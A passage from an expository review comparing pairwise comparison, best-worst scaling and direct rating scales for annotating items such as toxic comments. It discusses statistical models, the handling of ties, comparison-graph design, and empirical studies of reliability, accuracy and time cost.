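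The usual remedy is to add a penalty for extreme scores or a prior assumption that such scores are unlikely. A simple version adds imaginary votes to each side. Adding half a vote each turns 10 to 0 into 10.5 to 0.5 and gives a gap of 3.04, whereas adding a full vote each gives 2.40. The remedy produces a usable number, but its size depends largely on the researcher's choice, because the votes show only that the gap is probably large.

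### Ties and items that people can't tell apart

More votes reduce sampling error, but they can't make two items easier to tell apart. Suppose annotators comparing two comments split 5 to 5. The estimated gap is zero, but each comment's true share of the vote could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%. If they split 500 to 500, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. The researcher then knows that the crowd as a whole favours neither comment, so another thousand votes would be pointless.

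An even split doesn't necessarily mean that the comments look alike, because annotators may be weighing different qualities, such as swearing and contempt. Asking the same people again would distinguish this kind of disagreement from guessing.

Some tasks let annotators declare a tie, which the basic Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three simple treatments: dropping ties, counting each as half a win for both items, or counting it as a full win for both. Two older extensions of the model include ties directly. In P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's version, annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold *η*. The probability of a win is then

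P(*i* beats *j*) = *γ*ᵢ / (*γ*ᵢ + e^*η* *γ*ⱼ)

Roger Davidson's version keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to *γ*ᵢ/*γ*ⱼ, as Luce's assumption requires, and adds a number *ν* for how common ties are:

P(*i* ties with *j*) = *ν*√(*γ*ᵢ*γ*ⱼ) / (*γ*ᵢ + *γ*ⱼ + *ν*√(*γ*ᵢ*γ*ⱼ))

The choice can change the scores considerably. Suppose A beats B 8 times, loses twice and ties 10 times:

| Treatment of the ten ties | Gap between A and B |
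|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.39 |
| Half a win for each | 0.62 |
| A full win for each | 0.41 |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.90 |
| Davidson model | 1.39 |

Davidson's extension gives the same result as dropping the ties here, because there is only one pair. With more items, the ties also affect the scores, because both extensions assume that ties are more common between items with similar scores.

That assumption doesn't always hold. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties, but chatbots with similar ratings hardly tied more often than others. Ties were 37% more common for very easy questions and 35% more common for highly objective ones. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including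 ties, by about 0.5% to 3% in relative terms. This result may not carry over to comments, because a comment is the same in every comparison. A chatbot's rating averages over many questions, so two chatbots with equal ratings can give very different answers to any one of them.

Ameli and colleagues found that both extended models had errors above 10% when fitted to ties on Chatbot Arena, because one number can't describe how often every pair of chatbots ties. Letting that number vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold. In the 2022 test of machine learning algorithms, Davidson's model fitted worse than all three simple treatments, which surprised the researchers. For annotation, it seems sensible to record ties separately and check whether treating them differently changes the ranking.

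### Which pairs to compare

Researchers can rarely have annotators compare every pair, so they choose which pairs to include. These choices form a comparison graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that annotators compare. Shah and colleagues worked out how the graph's shape affects the error when *n* comparisons among *d* items are spread evenly over the lines. In a complete graph, where a line joins every pair, the total squared error grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*, and no other graph can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The worst-case error is between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n* for two clusters joined by a single line, and also for a chain in which annotators compare each item only with its neighbours.

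Two clusters of 50 comments contain 2,450 pairs, and a single link between the clusters adds one more. With ten votes per pair, the project collects 24,510 votes, but only ten compare one cluster with the other. If the comments are about equally toxic, the estimated gap between any two comments in different clusters has a standard error of at least 0.63, however precise the scores are within each cluster. Spreading the same number of votes over all 4,950 possible pairs would give each pair only about five votes, but the standard error of any gap would be about 0.13, because thousands of indirect routes would also connect the two comments.

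A graph with few lines can be enough if they are well placed. In an expander, each item may have only a few lines, but every large group of items is well connected to the rest. Its error also grows in proportion to *d*²/*n*. For 6,000 comments, a complete graph has about 18 million lines, while an expander that joins each comment to ten others has 30,000. Choosing pairs at random, with the same number for each comment, usually produces an expander. Shah and colleagues recommend expanders with few lines per item when the budget is small.

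In a star design, annotators compare every item with the same reference item. This has the same rate of error in theory, but it works poorly when many items are far from the reference, because the votes on them will be nearly unanimous.

Shah and colleagues tested five graphs in three tasks, each with 140 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The tasks involved the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities. The complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest, as the theory predicts.

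### Best-worst scores

A best-worst choice among four comments gives the order of five of the six pairs, so researchers could fit a Bradley-Terry model to those pairs. But the five results come from only two picks, so they are not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the standard errors too small.

Most projects use a simpler score: the share of an item's judgments in which annotators picked it as highest, minus the share in which they picked it as lowest. In the design that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used for words and phrases, each item appeared in eight sets of four, and ten people judged each set, giving 80 judgments per item. Suppose annotators pick a comment as most toxic in 44 of its 80 judgments and as least toxic in 12. Its score is 44/80 − 12/80 = 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. If the judgments are independent, the standard error is about 0.08.

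Scores range from −1 to 1, so a comment that annotators always pick as most toxic gets 1 instead of an infinite score. But a score of zero still doesn't correspond to a fixed level of toxicity. In each judgment, an annotator picks one comment as most toxic and one as least toxic, so if all comments appear equally often, the scores average zero however toxic the collection is.

The count also ignores how toxic the other comments in each set were, so a mildly rude comment scores higher if it appears among friendly ones. Placing each comment in several random sets reduces this problem. It also connects the comparison graph well, since eight sets of four can link a comment to as many as 24 others. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite earlier research in which simple counting gave similar results to more sophisticated models.

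Two comments can get the same score for different reasons. A comment that annotators pick as most toxic in 32 of 80 judgments and never as least toxic scores 0.40, but so can a comment that they pick as least toxic 12 times. Annotators may disagree about the second comment, or some of its sets may have contained much worse comments, and the score alone doesn't show which.

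## What happened when both formats were tested on the same material?

Researchers who test both formats on the same items need to put the results in a common form. Many convert the scores into comparisons, as Zhao and colleagues did with the painting experts' ratings. Researchers can then count how often the choices in each format are wrong, or how often people disagree about them.

### Errors about which item is higher

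For *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each task had 100 participants, who were randomly given one of two versions. In one version, they answered with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. In the other, they saw the same questions in pairs and chose which answer was larger. For five tasks, the researchers knew the true answers and could count errors. The other two tasks, on product taglines and search results, had no true scores, so the researchers measured how often participants disagreed.

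| Task | Error in direct comparisons | Error in converted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% |

Scores converted to comparisons did worse than direct comparisons in all seven tasks. If the formats were equally good, direct comparisons would do better in all seven by chance only once in 128 times. The size of the gap varied a lot. Distance estimates were barely better than guessing, which has a 50% error rate, while people who compared the distances directly were right 83% of the time. With only about 50 people per version, the two-point gap for taglines could easily be chance. Ties may also explain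 part of the gap for spelling mistakes, because a tie between two scores counted as half an error and ties are likely when the answers are small whole numbers.

These results undermine a natural argument for collecting scores, which is that they determine the order of the items but can't be recovered from it, and so seem to contain all the information in comparisons and more. A person who compares two items directly makes a new judgment, which may contain information that their scores would not. A theorem called the data processing inequality implies that processing data can't add information about the thing the data measure, but this only applies to comparisons computed from the scores.

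Suppose a participant guesses that one pair of cities is 2,000 km apart and another pair 2,500 km, and that each guess could be off by 1,000 km. Ranking the pairs by these guesses keeps all of that error. Someone who only has to say which pair is further apart may not estimate either distance, and might instead picture both pairs on a map, where the difference could be obvious.

A lower error rate per comparison doesn't guarantee better final scores, because a comparison usually carries less information than a score. The experiments also don't show how long a single judgment takes, because the researchers timed whole tasks, and putting the questions in pairs may have reduced the number of answers.

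### Later tests with the same people

Shah and colleagues had different people use each format, but Zhao and colleagues had the same painting experts use both, so the results can't be due to one group being better at the task. All five experts in a genre agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on only 28.7% of the same pairs when the researchers derived the choices from ratings. The researchers also looked at 15 combinations of genre and quality, such as colour in landscapes. After correction for chance, agreement was higher for direct comparisons in 12 of them.

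*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* reports a similar result from a small study of image captions. Its eight participants agreed on 95% of their direct comparisons but only 85% of the choices derived from their ratings. However, the pairs they compared directly differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, while the captions in the rating task differed by about 1.4, so the direct comparisons should have been easier. A third task, choosing between two captions for the same image, gives a fairer test. Those pairs differed by only 1.16 points on average, so they should have been slightly harder than the pairs in the rating task, but people still agreed 90% of the time. The tasks used different captions, though, and each had only ten questions.

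*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that people agreed more when they rated paintings than when they compared them directly. Seven people rated ten paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them, and also compared paintings in pairs. The researchers removed two people whose answers hardly varied. Averaged over the four conditions, the remaining five agreed on about 72% of the choices derived from ratings but only about 52% of direct comparisons, which is close to chance.

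This result is weak evidence against comparison. Each condition had only five direct comparisons, so one different answer changes the agreement between two people by 20 percentage points. The researchers also dropped pairs that a person had rated equally, which probably removed many of the hardest choices from the ratings but not from the comparisons. Still, people's tastes in art may really differ, in which case comparison probably wouldn't make them agree.

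### Reliability with equal numbers of annotations

Annotation projects usually combine many judgments into one score per item, so the reliability of the final scores may matter more than the error in a single judgment. Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared a nine-point rating scale with best-worst scaling on 3,207 English words and short phrases, which crowdworkers judged for positive or negative feeling. They collected about 64,000 annotations in each format, or 20 ratings per term.

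Best-worst scaling had a split-half reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for ratings. Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from two random halves of the annotations. The difference was statistically significant, and it was larger with fewer annotations. The crowdworkers weren't careless with the rating scale, since on average a worker's ratings correlated at 0.9 with the mean of the other workers' ratings.

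The two formats differed most on phrases whose meaning is harder to work out:

| Terms | Number | Best-worst scaling | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a degree adverb, such as "very" | 724 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Phrases with a modal verb, such as "might" | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator, such as "not" | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator, such as "not hurt" | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

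Positive phrases with a negator probably express similar, mild degrees of feeling, and correlations are lower when items differ little, which may partly explain the figure of 0.17. But this applies to both formats, so it doesn't explain why ratings did so much worse. Workers also disagreed more when rating these phrases, with a standard deviation of 1.17 points, compared with 0.81 for all terms.

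The two formats also put these 83 phrases in unrelated orders, with a correlation of −0.05. Noise alone probably doesn't explain this, because two noisy measures of the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here would be roughly 0.5 for the full set of annotations. The formats may therefore have measured partly different things. On the rating scale, zero meant "not at all positive or negative", so a worker had to decide whether "nothing wrong" is positive or neutral. In best-worst scaling, the worker only had to compare it with three other terms. The higher reliability of one format doesn't show that its order is correct.

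Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of annotations in each format, but a best-worst annotation involves more work because the worker reads four terms and picks two, rather than reading one term and picking a number. In the full dataset, workers therefore saw each term 80 times in best-worst sets and 20 times on the rating scale.

Best-worst scaling reached a reliability of 0.95 with three annotations per term, while ratings needed ten. Three best-worst annotations involve reading twelve terms and making six picks, compared with ten terms and ten picks for ten ratings. The extra reading hardly matters for words and short phrases, but it could take up most of the time for long comments. The researchers did not measure the mental effort that each format requires.

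### More judgments behind each score

Two other studies that favour comparison have a similar imbalance. In *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019) had 389 people judge the attractiveness of 30 faces in both formats, in random order. Across the faces, the group's average ratings and the best-worst scores had a correlation of 0.99.

The formats differed more for individuals. At the end of the session, each person ranked six sets of three faces. In all six sets, people's own best-worst scores predicted these rankings better than their ratings did. But ranking three faces is itself a comparison, so this test may favour best-worst scaling. Burton and colleagues recognised this and ran a second experiment without a ranking task. They randomly assigned 332 people to one of the two formats and had them judge how distinctive the faces were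 on two occasions, usually five or six days apart. People who used best-worst scaling were more consistent with their earlier answers.

In both experiments, however, each person rated a face once but saw it in five different best-worst sets. Several judgments are usually more reliable than one, whatever the format. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, the average of five ratings with independent errors would have a reliability of 0.88. Repeated ratings would probably help less than this, because people might remember their earlier ones. The experiments support best-worst scaling as a practical way to measure one person's impressions, but they don't show that a best-worst judgment is more reliable than a rating.

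The imbalance is larger in the painting study, where each expert gave a painting only one rating for each quality, while the same painting appeared in about 24 comparisons. The comparisons also took about fifteen times as long in total. Zhao and colleagues used Kendall's *W* to measure how well the experts' rankings agreed, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning identical rankings. It was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for those based on ratings. A single expert's ranking also correlated more strongly with the full panel's when it was based on comparisons (0.860 on average) than when it was based on ratings (0.791).

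Comparisons also produced better agreement on individual pairs, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how many judgments go into a ranking. The experts saw reference paintings for the score levels, so a lack of guidance about the scale probably doesn't explain the difference. Comparison helped most with overall quality and "artistic conception" (roughly, the mood a painting creates) and least with colour. This fits the idea that comparison is most useful when the criterion is vague.

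### Marking errors side by side

Annotators can also see items side by side without having to choose between them. Song, Riley and colleagues tested this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025). In the first condition, translators marked the errors in one machine translation at a time and labelled each by type and severity. A major error usually added 5 points to the translation's score and a minor error 1 point, so lower scores were better. In the second condition, they did the same for two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only chose the better one, on a five-point scale that allowed ties.

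The material was 377 Chinese passages with English translations and 104 English passages with German translations. The same three translators judged each translation in all three conditions. Most of the systems in each pair were close in quality, which made the task hard. To compare the conditions, the researchers recorded whether each translator rated the first translation better than, worse than or equal to the second. They then computed Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

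| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The only clear gain came from marking errors side by side in English to German. Choosing the better translation without marking errors hardly improved on marking errors in one translation at a time (0.24 against 0.23), although it is less work. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision clearer, while a translator who only chooses has to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their head.

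Comparing translations may be harder when passages are long. For the longest third of the English passages, translators agreed less when they only chose the better translation (0.16) than when they marked errors in one translation at a time (0.23). For the shortest third, they agreed more when they only chose (0.31 against 0.19). In Chinese to English, even marking errors in two translations side by side did worse on the longest passages than marking them in one translation at a time. Experiments with single words or faces may therefore overstate how well comparison works for long texts.

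Marking errors side by side had a much larger effect on whether translators marked the same wrong phrase in both translations that contained it. In Chinese to English, they did so 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% of the time when they saw them together. In English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference by making that translation look worse. Accordingly, ties between Chinese-to-English translations rose from 7% to 17% when translators marked errors side by side.

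The format may not explain all of this improvement. The researchers collected the single-translation annotations in 2023 and the side-by-side annotations in 2024, and the translators had worked on other projects in the meantime. Consistency also rose for pairs of translations that the translators never saw together, from 27% to 47% in Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% in English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations gives people firmer standards, which they then apply elsewhere. Another year of practice could have the same effect. Even if practice explains this entire increase, consistency rose by 21 and 16 percentage points more for translations shown together.

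The researchers also excluded one Chinese-to-English translator, who had marked about 6,900 errors in the side-by-side condition, compared with an average of about 2,600. They removed every passage this person had worked on, leaving 220 of 377. Excluding such an outlier may be reasonable, but the decision was based on the side-by-side annotations, so it could make that condition look better than it was. The consistency results hardly change when the translator's work is included. The alpha values for Chinese to English cover only the remaining 220 passages, and the gain there is small anyway.

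### Comparisons against a majority vote

Many toxicity datasets use yes-or-no votes instead of numerical scores. Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested comparisons against majority votes, but only with simulated annotators. They created 512 items and 100 annotators with differing perceptions and thresholds. For the votes, three annotators judged each item and the majority decided its label. For the comparisons, annotators compared random pairs of items, and the researchers computed scores with the Elo system, which updates chess players' ratings after each game. Items with scores above zero received a positive label.

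Comparisons did better than voting when annotators had very different thresholds, and still did, by a slightly smaller margin, when the researchers tested larger numbers of votes. When annotators differed more in how they perceived the items, or when some answered at random, the two methods performed about equally for the same number of tasks. In those cases, comparisons did better only when the researchers added more of them while keeping three votes per item. The researchers argue that voting has less room to improve as tasks are added.

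The simulation also made the task easier for comparisons in a way that real data would not. The true boundary between positive and negative items was exactly at the average, and Elo scores that start at zero always average zero, so zero was automatically the correct cut-off. In a real collection, perhaps 5% of comments are toxic, so a cut-off at the average would label far too many comments toxic. Majority votes are also a weak baseline because they discard information. A comment with two yes votes out of three gets the same label as one with three.

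The researchers' experiment with people didn't compare the two methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of two Twitter conversations about climate change had more disagreement among its participants. The 41 conversations formed 820 pairs, and two workers judged each pair. The researchers then checked how well random subsets of these judgments reproduced the labels from the full set.

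They found that the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of items, rather than to the number of possible pairs. Going from 41 items to 6,000 would require about 2.3 times as many comparisons per item, whereas comparing every pair would require about 150 times as many. This is useful for planning, but accuracy was measured against the full set of comparisons, so the experiment shows how quickly the labels stabilize and doesn't test whether they are correct.

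### Where the format makes a difference

The format matters less when many people judge each item. With nearly 400 judges, average ratings and best-worst scores for faces were almost interchangeable. For words and phrases, the correlation between the two formats rose from 0.85 with three annotations per term to 0.93 with twenty. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of translation systems, and all three conditions produced the same winner in nine of them. In the tenth, the simple choices favoured the other system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Averaging removes much of the noise in ratings, so comparison should help most when a project has only a few annotations per item or needs reliable scores from individual annotators. The phrases with negators are an exception, since the two formats still gave different results for them after twenty annotations per term.

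There is fairly strong evidence that people order items more consistently when they compare them directly than when a researcher derives the order from their ratings. The evidence covers different tasks and both experts and crowdworkers, and the main contrary result is based on five people. It is harder to predict how much comparison will help. The gap was large for distances between cities, which few people can estimate well in kilometres or miles, and small for ages, which people often estimate. But it was also small for taglines, where comparison might seem likely to help more because the criteria are vague.

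The evidence that comparisons produce more *accurate* labels is weaker. Only five of Shah and colleagues' tasks had true answers, and those involved facts such as distances and ages. For sentiment, art and translation, the studies mainly show that comparisons increase agreement or make scores easier to reproduce. None of the human experiments here tested both formats on toxic comments, so applying the results to toxicity ratings is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The studies also don't establish that comparisons give more reliable scores for the same amount of work, because the comparison formats with the most reliable scores usually required more reading or more judgments per item.

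## When is direct scoring the better choice?

A comparison is usually less noisy than a score, but it contains less information. An annotator choosing the more toxic of two comments has two possible answers, so the choice carries at most one bit. A slider with 101 positions could carry up to 6.7 bits, although the experiments Miller reviewed suggest that people don't distinguish that many levels.

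Comparisons also require many more judgments if a project wants every pair. Rating 50 paintings takes one expert 50 judgments, while comparing all of them takes 1,225. Zhao and colleagues used only 612 pairs per genre, which is still about twelve times as many judgments as rating each painting once. To check that 612 was enough, they had an AI model judge all the pairs, then recomputed the scores from random subsets of its judgments. Scores from 612 pairs had a rank correlation of 0.986 with those from the full set. Experts may be less consistent than the model and so need more pairs.

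### Error falls at the same rate in both formats

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues worked out which format gives the smaller error for the same number of judgments. Suppose annotators make *n* judgments, spread evenly over *d* items or over all pairs of them. A direct score is the item's true value plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*c. Comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V with noise *σ*ₒ, and the true values lie between −*B* and *B*. If *n* is large enough, the average squared error per item is

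scores: *σ*c² × *d*/*n*

comparisons: between 0.0008*κ* *σ*ₒ² × *d*/*n* and (5/*κ*²) *σ*ₒ² × *d*/*n*

These are minimax errors, the errors of the best possible method when the true values are as unfavourable as they can be. *κ* is the probability that an annotator orders the two items furthest apart correctly, multiplied by the probability of ordering them wrongly, so it is small when the vote on that pair would be nearly unanimous.

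Both errors are proportional to *d*/*n*. Doubling the number of judgments halves the error in either format, so a larger budget doesn't change which format is better. The choice depends on the noise in each kind of judgment and on how widely the true values are spread. Simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) fit this result. Using only scores, only comparisons or a mixture recovered the true values almost equally well at every budget, with a slight edge for using only comparisons.

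The theorem treats all scoring errors as independent noise. But Ben consistently scores two points higher than Ana, and researchers can partly correct for that difference, so the theorem may be too pessimistic about scores when each annotator rates many items.

### The bounds leave most cases undecided

If *B* and *σ*ₒ are both 1, annotators order the two most distant items correctly 97.7% of the time, so *κ* is 0.977 × 0.023, or about 0.022. The lower bound for comparisons is then 0.000018 × *d*/*n* and the upper bound is about 10,100 × *d*/*n*. Comparisons are guaranteed to be more accurate only if the noise in scores exceeds 100, and scores only if it is below 0.0042. The noise in any realistic project falls between these limits, because the true values span just two units, so noise of 100 would make the scores worthless and noise of 0.0042 would make them almost perfect.

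In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a later paper by Shah and colleagues, comparisons are better when *b*ᵤ*σ*ₒ² < *σ*c² and scores are better when *b*ₗ*σ*ₒ² > *σ*c². The multipliers *b*ᵤ and *b*ₗ depend on *B* and *σ*ₒ but not on the number of items or judgments. They also contain constants whose values the paper does not give. Even if those constants were equal, *b*ᵤ would be about 2,800 times *b*ₗ in the example above. The paper leaves the exact boundary between the two cases to future work.

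Under a standard large-sample approximation, the average error from comparisons is about 0.79*σ*ₒ² × *d*/*n* if Case V is correct and all the items are close together. It rises to about 0.98*σ*ₒ² × *d*/*n* if the true values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and *σ*ₒ is 1, because comparing distant items gives less information. In that example, a comparison is about as informative as a score when both are equally noisy. Subtracting one score from another gives noise of 1.41*σ*c, so comparing the items directly has to be roughly 30% less noisy than subtracting their scores for the two methods to be equally accurate. A wider spread makes it harder for comparisons to match the accuracy of scores.

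### Scores from five workers

Shah and colleagues also tested the formats on three of their seven tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers at random from each group, estimated the answers from those workers' judgments and compared the estimates with the truth. Kendall's tau in the table is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, scores |
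|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparisons ordered the items better than direct scores in all three tasks. On squared error, which also counts how far off each estimate is, comparisons were clearly better for distances, and direct scores were better for spelling by only 0.008. That is effectively a tie, since the later paper gives margins of error of 0.035 and 0.045.

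The researchers rescaled every set of estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values, which made the test easier for comparisons. Comparisons can't supply those endpoints, so a project that doesn't know them would have larger errors.

The later paper also revises the error rates for single judgments from the seven tasks. The error in converted distance scores is now 20% instead of 46%. For taglines, scores now have a slightly lower error than direct comparisons (42% against 44%), so comparison no longer did better in every task. But the pooled distance scores have a tau of 0.085, which fits the old figure better, since an error of 46% corresponds to a tau of 0.08 and an error of 20% to a tau of 0.6. One worker's wild guesses could also distort an average of five, so it remains unclear which figure is right, and the distance result is weaker evidence for comparison than it first appears.

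### A slider against iterated best-worst scaling

In *Baby Bear*, Han and colleagues looked for a cheap way to score large collections, using iterated best-worst scaling, a more thorough form of best-worst scaling, as their reference. An annotator first picks the most positive and the most negative of four product reviews. These two become benchmarks, and every later set contains both plus two new reviews. New reviews that rank above the upper benchmark go into a top group, those below the lower one go into a bottom group, and the rest go into a middle group. The procedure then starts again within each group. Three rounds produce 27 ordered groups, and four produce 81.

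Annotators must read four reviews in each set to place two new ones, so three rounds take about six readings per review, compared with one for a slider rating. The researchers considered this too expensive for large collections.

They tested six cheaper interfaces on 100 Amazon reviews, collecting ten ratings per review in each. Three asked one question about the reviewer's feeling, and the other three had separate scales for positive and negative feeling.

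| Interface | Intraclass correlation, one rating | Correlation of mean rating with stars |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Slider | 0.74 | 0.881 |
| Visual analogue scale | 0.64 | 0.877 |
| Seven-point scale, two questions | 0.60 | 0.828 |
| Slider, two questions | 0.65 | 0.872 |
| Visual analogue scale, two questions | 0.65 | 0.879 |

The single slider and the seven-point scale tied on both measures. Han and colleagues recommend the slider because it was the fastest and because a single slider rating agreed better with the iterated best-worst ranking. They also trained a language model on 4,000 slider annotations, and its predictions correlated with that ranking at 0.73.

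The study treats the best-worst ranking as the target, so it can show that a slider comes close to that ranking but not that a slider is more accurate. The ranking has its own errors, because only one worker judged each set and a review placed in the wrong group in the first round can't leave it later. The star ratings are an independent check, but they are also absolute ratings, so they may be biased toward interfaces of the same kind. The results still support using a slider when a project has thousands of items and an approximate order is enough.

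### What comparisons cost in time

Han and colleagues cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as labelling items one at a time. The estimate comes from *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* (Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022), where four trained linguists looked for bias in employees' messages praising colleagues, such as "You're a great engineer for a woman!" Assigning a sentence to categories of bias took an average of 25 seconds, and a best-worst choice among four sentences took about 60. For 107 sentences, the totals were about 45 minutes for categorizing and 3.5 hours for best-worst scaling.

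A best-worst choice therefore took 2.4 times as long as a label, and the rest of the difference comes from using about two sets per sentence. With 1.5 sets per sentence, which Glenn and colleagues describe as a common minimum, the overall ratio would be 3.6. Labeling also produced categories instead of scores, although the share of annotators who saw any bias in a sentence correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score.

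Comparison wastes more effort when the trait is rare. In a larger collection at the same company, 452 of 4,224 sentences contained bias. If annotators saw random sets of four, about 64% of the sets would contain no biased sentence, and only about 6% would contain two or more. Annotators would spend most of their effort ranking unbiased sentences. The same would apply to a collection with few toxic comments, unless the researchers first filtered out the harmless ones, as Glenn and colleagues did.

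Direct scoring is also more convenient when new items keep arriving, because an annotator can score a new comment on the existing scale. Best-worst scores are relative to the collection, so Glenn and colleagues conclude that adding a second dataset requires a new annotation job on both datasets together.

Pairwise comparisons aren't always slower than direct scoring. Shah and colleagues found that the comparison version of every task took less time. Judging ages, for example, took 31 seconds with comparisons and 70 with scores. But if the ten photographs in the age task formed only five pairs, each comparison took 6.2 seconds and each score took 7, which is almost the same. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, eight people took about ten seconds per rating and were not significantly faster at comparisons, which involved about twice as much reading.

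Asking for an amount as well as a choice may add little time to a comparison. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), annotators reported that choosing the better of two answers and stating how much they would pay for it took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone.

### Exam essays at equal cost

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher compared direct scoring and pairwise comparison for the same amount of work. They used 150 English essays from a national exam in England. Examiners had marked the essays out of 40 and, in a separate study, compared them in random pairs. Benton and Gallacher measured how well each set of scores predicted the same students' results in other English assessments.

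A comparison took 3.5 minutes, and marking an essay took about 7, by a rough estimate from examiners' recollections. Each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons, so the comparisons took more than 20 minutes per essay, about as long as having three examiners mark it. Yet the comparisons predicted the other results only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Adjusting the marks for each examiner's mean and spread improved the marks further.

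Benton and Gallacher also recreated the comparisons from marks. For each pair that a judge had compared, they took one examiner's marks for both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. Scores from these artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as scores from the real ones. The researchers concluded that comparison helped because it collected many judgments per essay and combined them with a statistical model, rather than because judges saw two essays together.

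In the painting study, by contrast, experts agreed less on choices derived from their ratings. The marks may have lost less information because the examiners used a 40-point scale and spent several minutes on each essay, while the painting experts used a five-point scale. Crowdworkers who rate a comment in a few seconds probably resemble neither group.

### Scores can beat rankings even when scale use is arbitrary

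Wang and Shah prove that scores can be more useful than their order alone, even if people use the scale in unknown and arbitrary ways, provided that each person gives a better item a higher score. Many researchers believe that only the order of each person's scores is useful in such cases.

In the simplest case, two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each score one of two items, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings will pick the better item half the time. Choosing the item with the higher score can be just as bad, because if Ben scores everything above Ana's highest score, his item always wins, though it is the better one only half the time.

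Wang and Shah's solution is to choose the item with the higher score most of the time, and more often when the gap between the scores is larger. One version chooses it with probability

½ (1 + *g*/(1 + *g*))

where *g* is the gap. Take the mildest and the middle comment from the earlier example, which Ana rates 2 and 4 and Ben rates 5 and 6. There are two equally likely assignments:

| Assignment | Scores | Gap | Probability of choosing the more toxic comment |
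|---|---|---|---|
| Ana rates the mild comment, Ben the middle one | 2 and 6 | 4 | 90% |
| Ana rates the middle comment, Ben the mild one | 4 and 5 | 1 | 25% |

In the second case, the milder comment has the higher score, so the method is usually wrong. But its average accuracy over the two cases is 57.5%, which is better than guessing.

This works because the gap between the scores is always larger when they rank the comments correctly. Ben tends to give higher scores, which widens the gap when he has the more toxic comment and narrows or reverses it when he has the milder one. Even a reversed gap is smaller than the correct one would have been, because both reviewers score the more toxic comment higher. The size of the gap is therefore informative even though nobody knows how either reviewer uses the scale. No deterministic rule can guarantee an advantage over guessing in this case.

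Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two of them. If every true ranking is equally likely in advance, their method is more likely to recover the whole order than any method based only on the reviewers' rankings. The size of the improvement isn't guaranteed, and it can be small. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the two-item method made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. When both reviewers used the scale perfectly, it made only 25% fewer, although trusting the scores would have led to no errors.

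Wang and Shah compare scores with the rankings those scores imply, so their result doesn't show that scores are better than newly collected comparisons. They note that in quick crowdsourcing tasks, people's scores may not match how they would rank the items, and that ranking is often easier and faster. Their setting is closer to peer review, where reviewers spend a long time on each item.

Coarse scales also limit direct scoring. According to *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025), results that favour scores, such as Wang and Shah's, rely on continuous scales. If someone can only rate comments as "toxic" or "not toxic", their ratings reveal the order of two comments only when the rater's threshold lies between the two. Finding people with the right thresholds takes many ratings, even if nobody makes mistakes. The paper concludes that comparisons need far fewer judgments than coarse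 ratings to produce a fine-grained order.

### Choosing with a pilot

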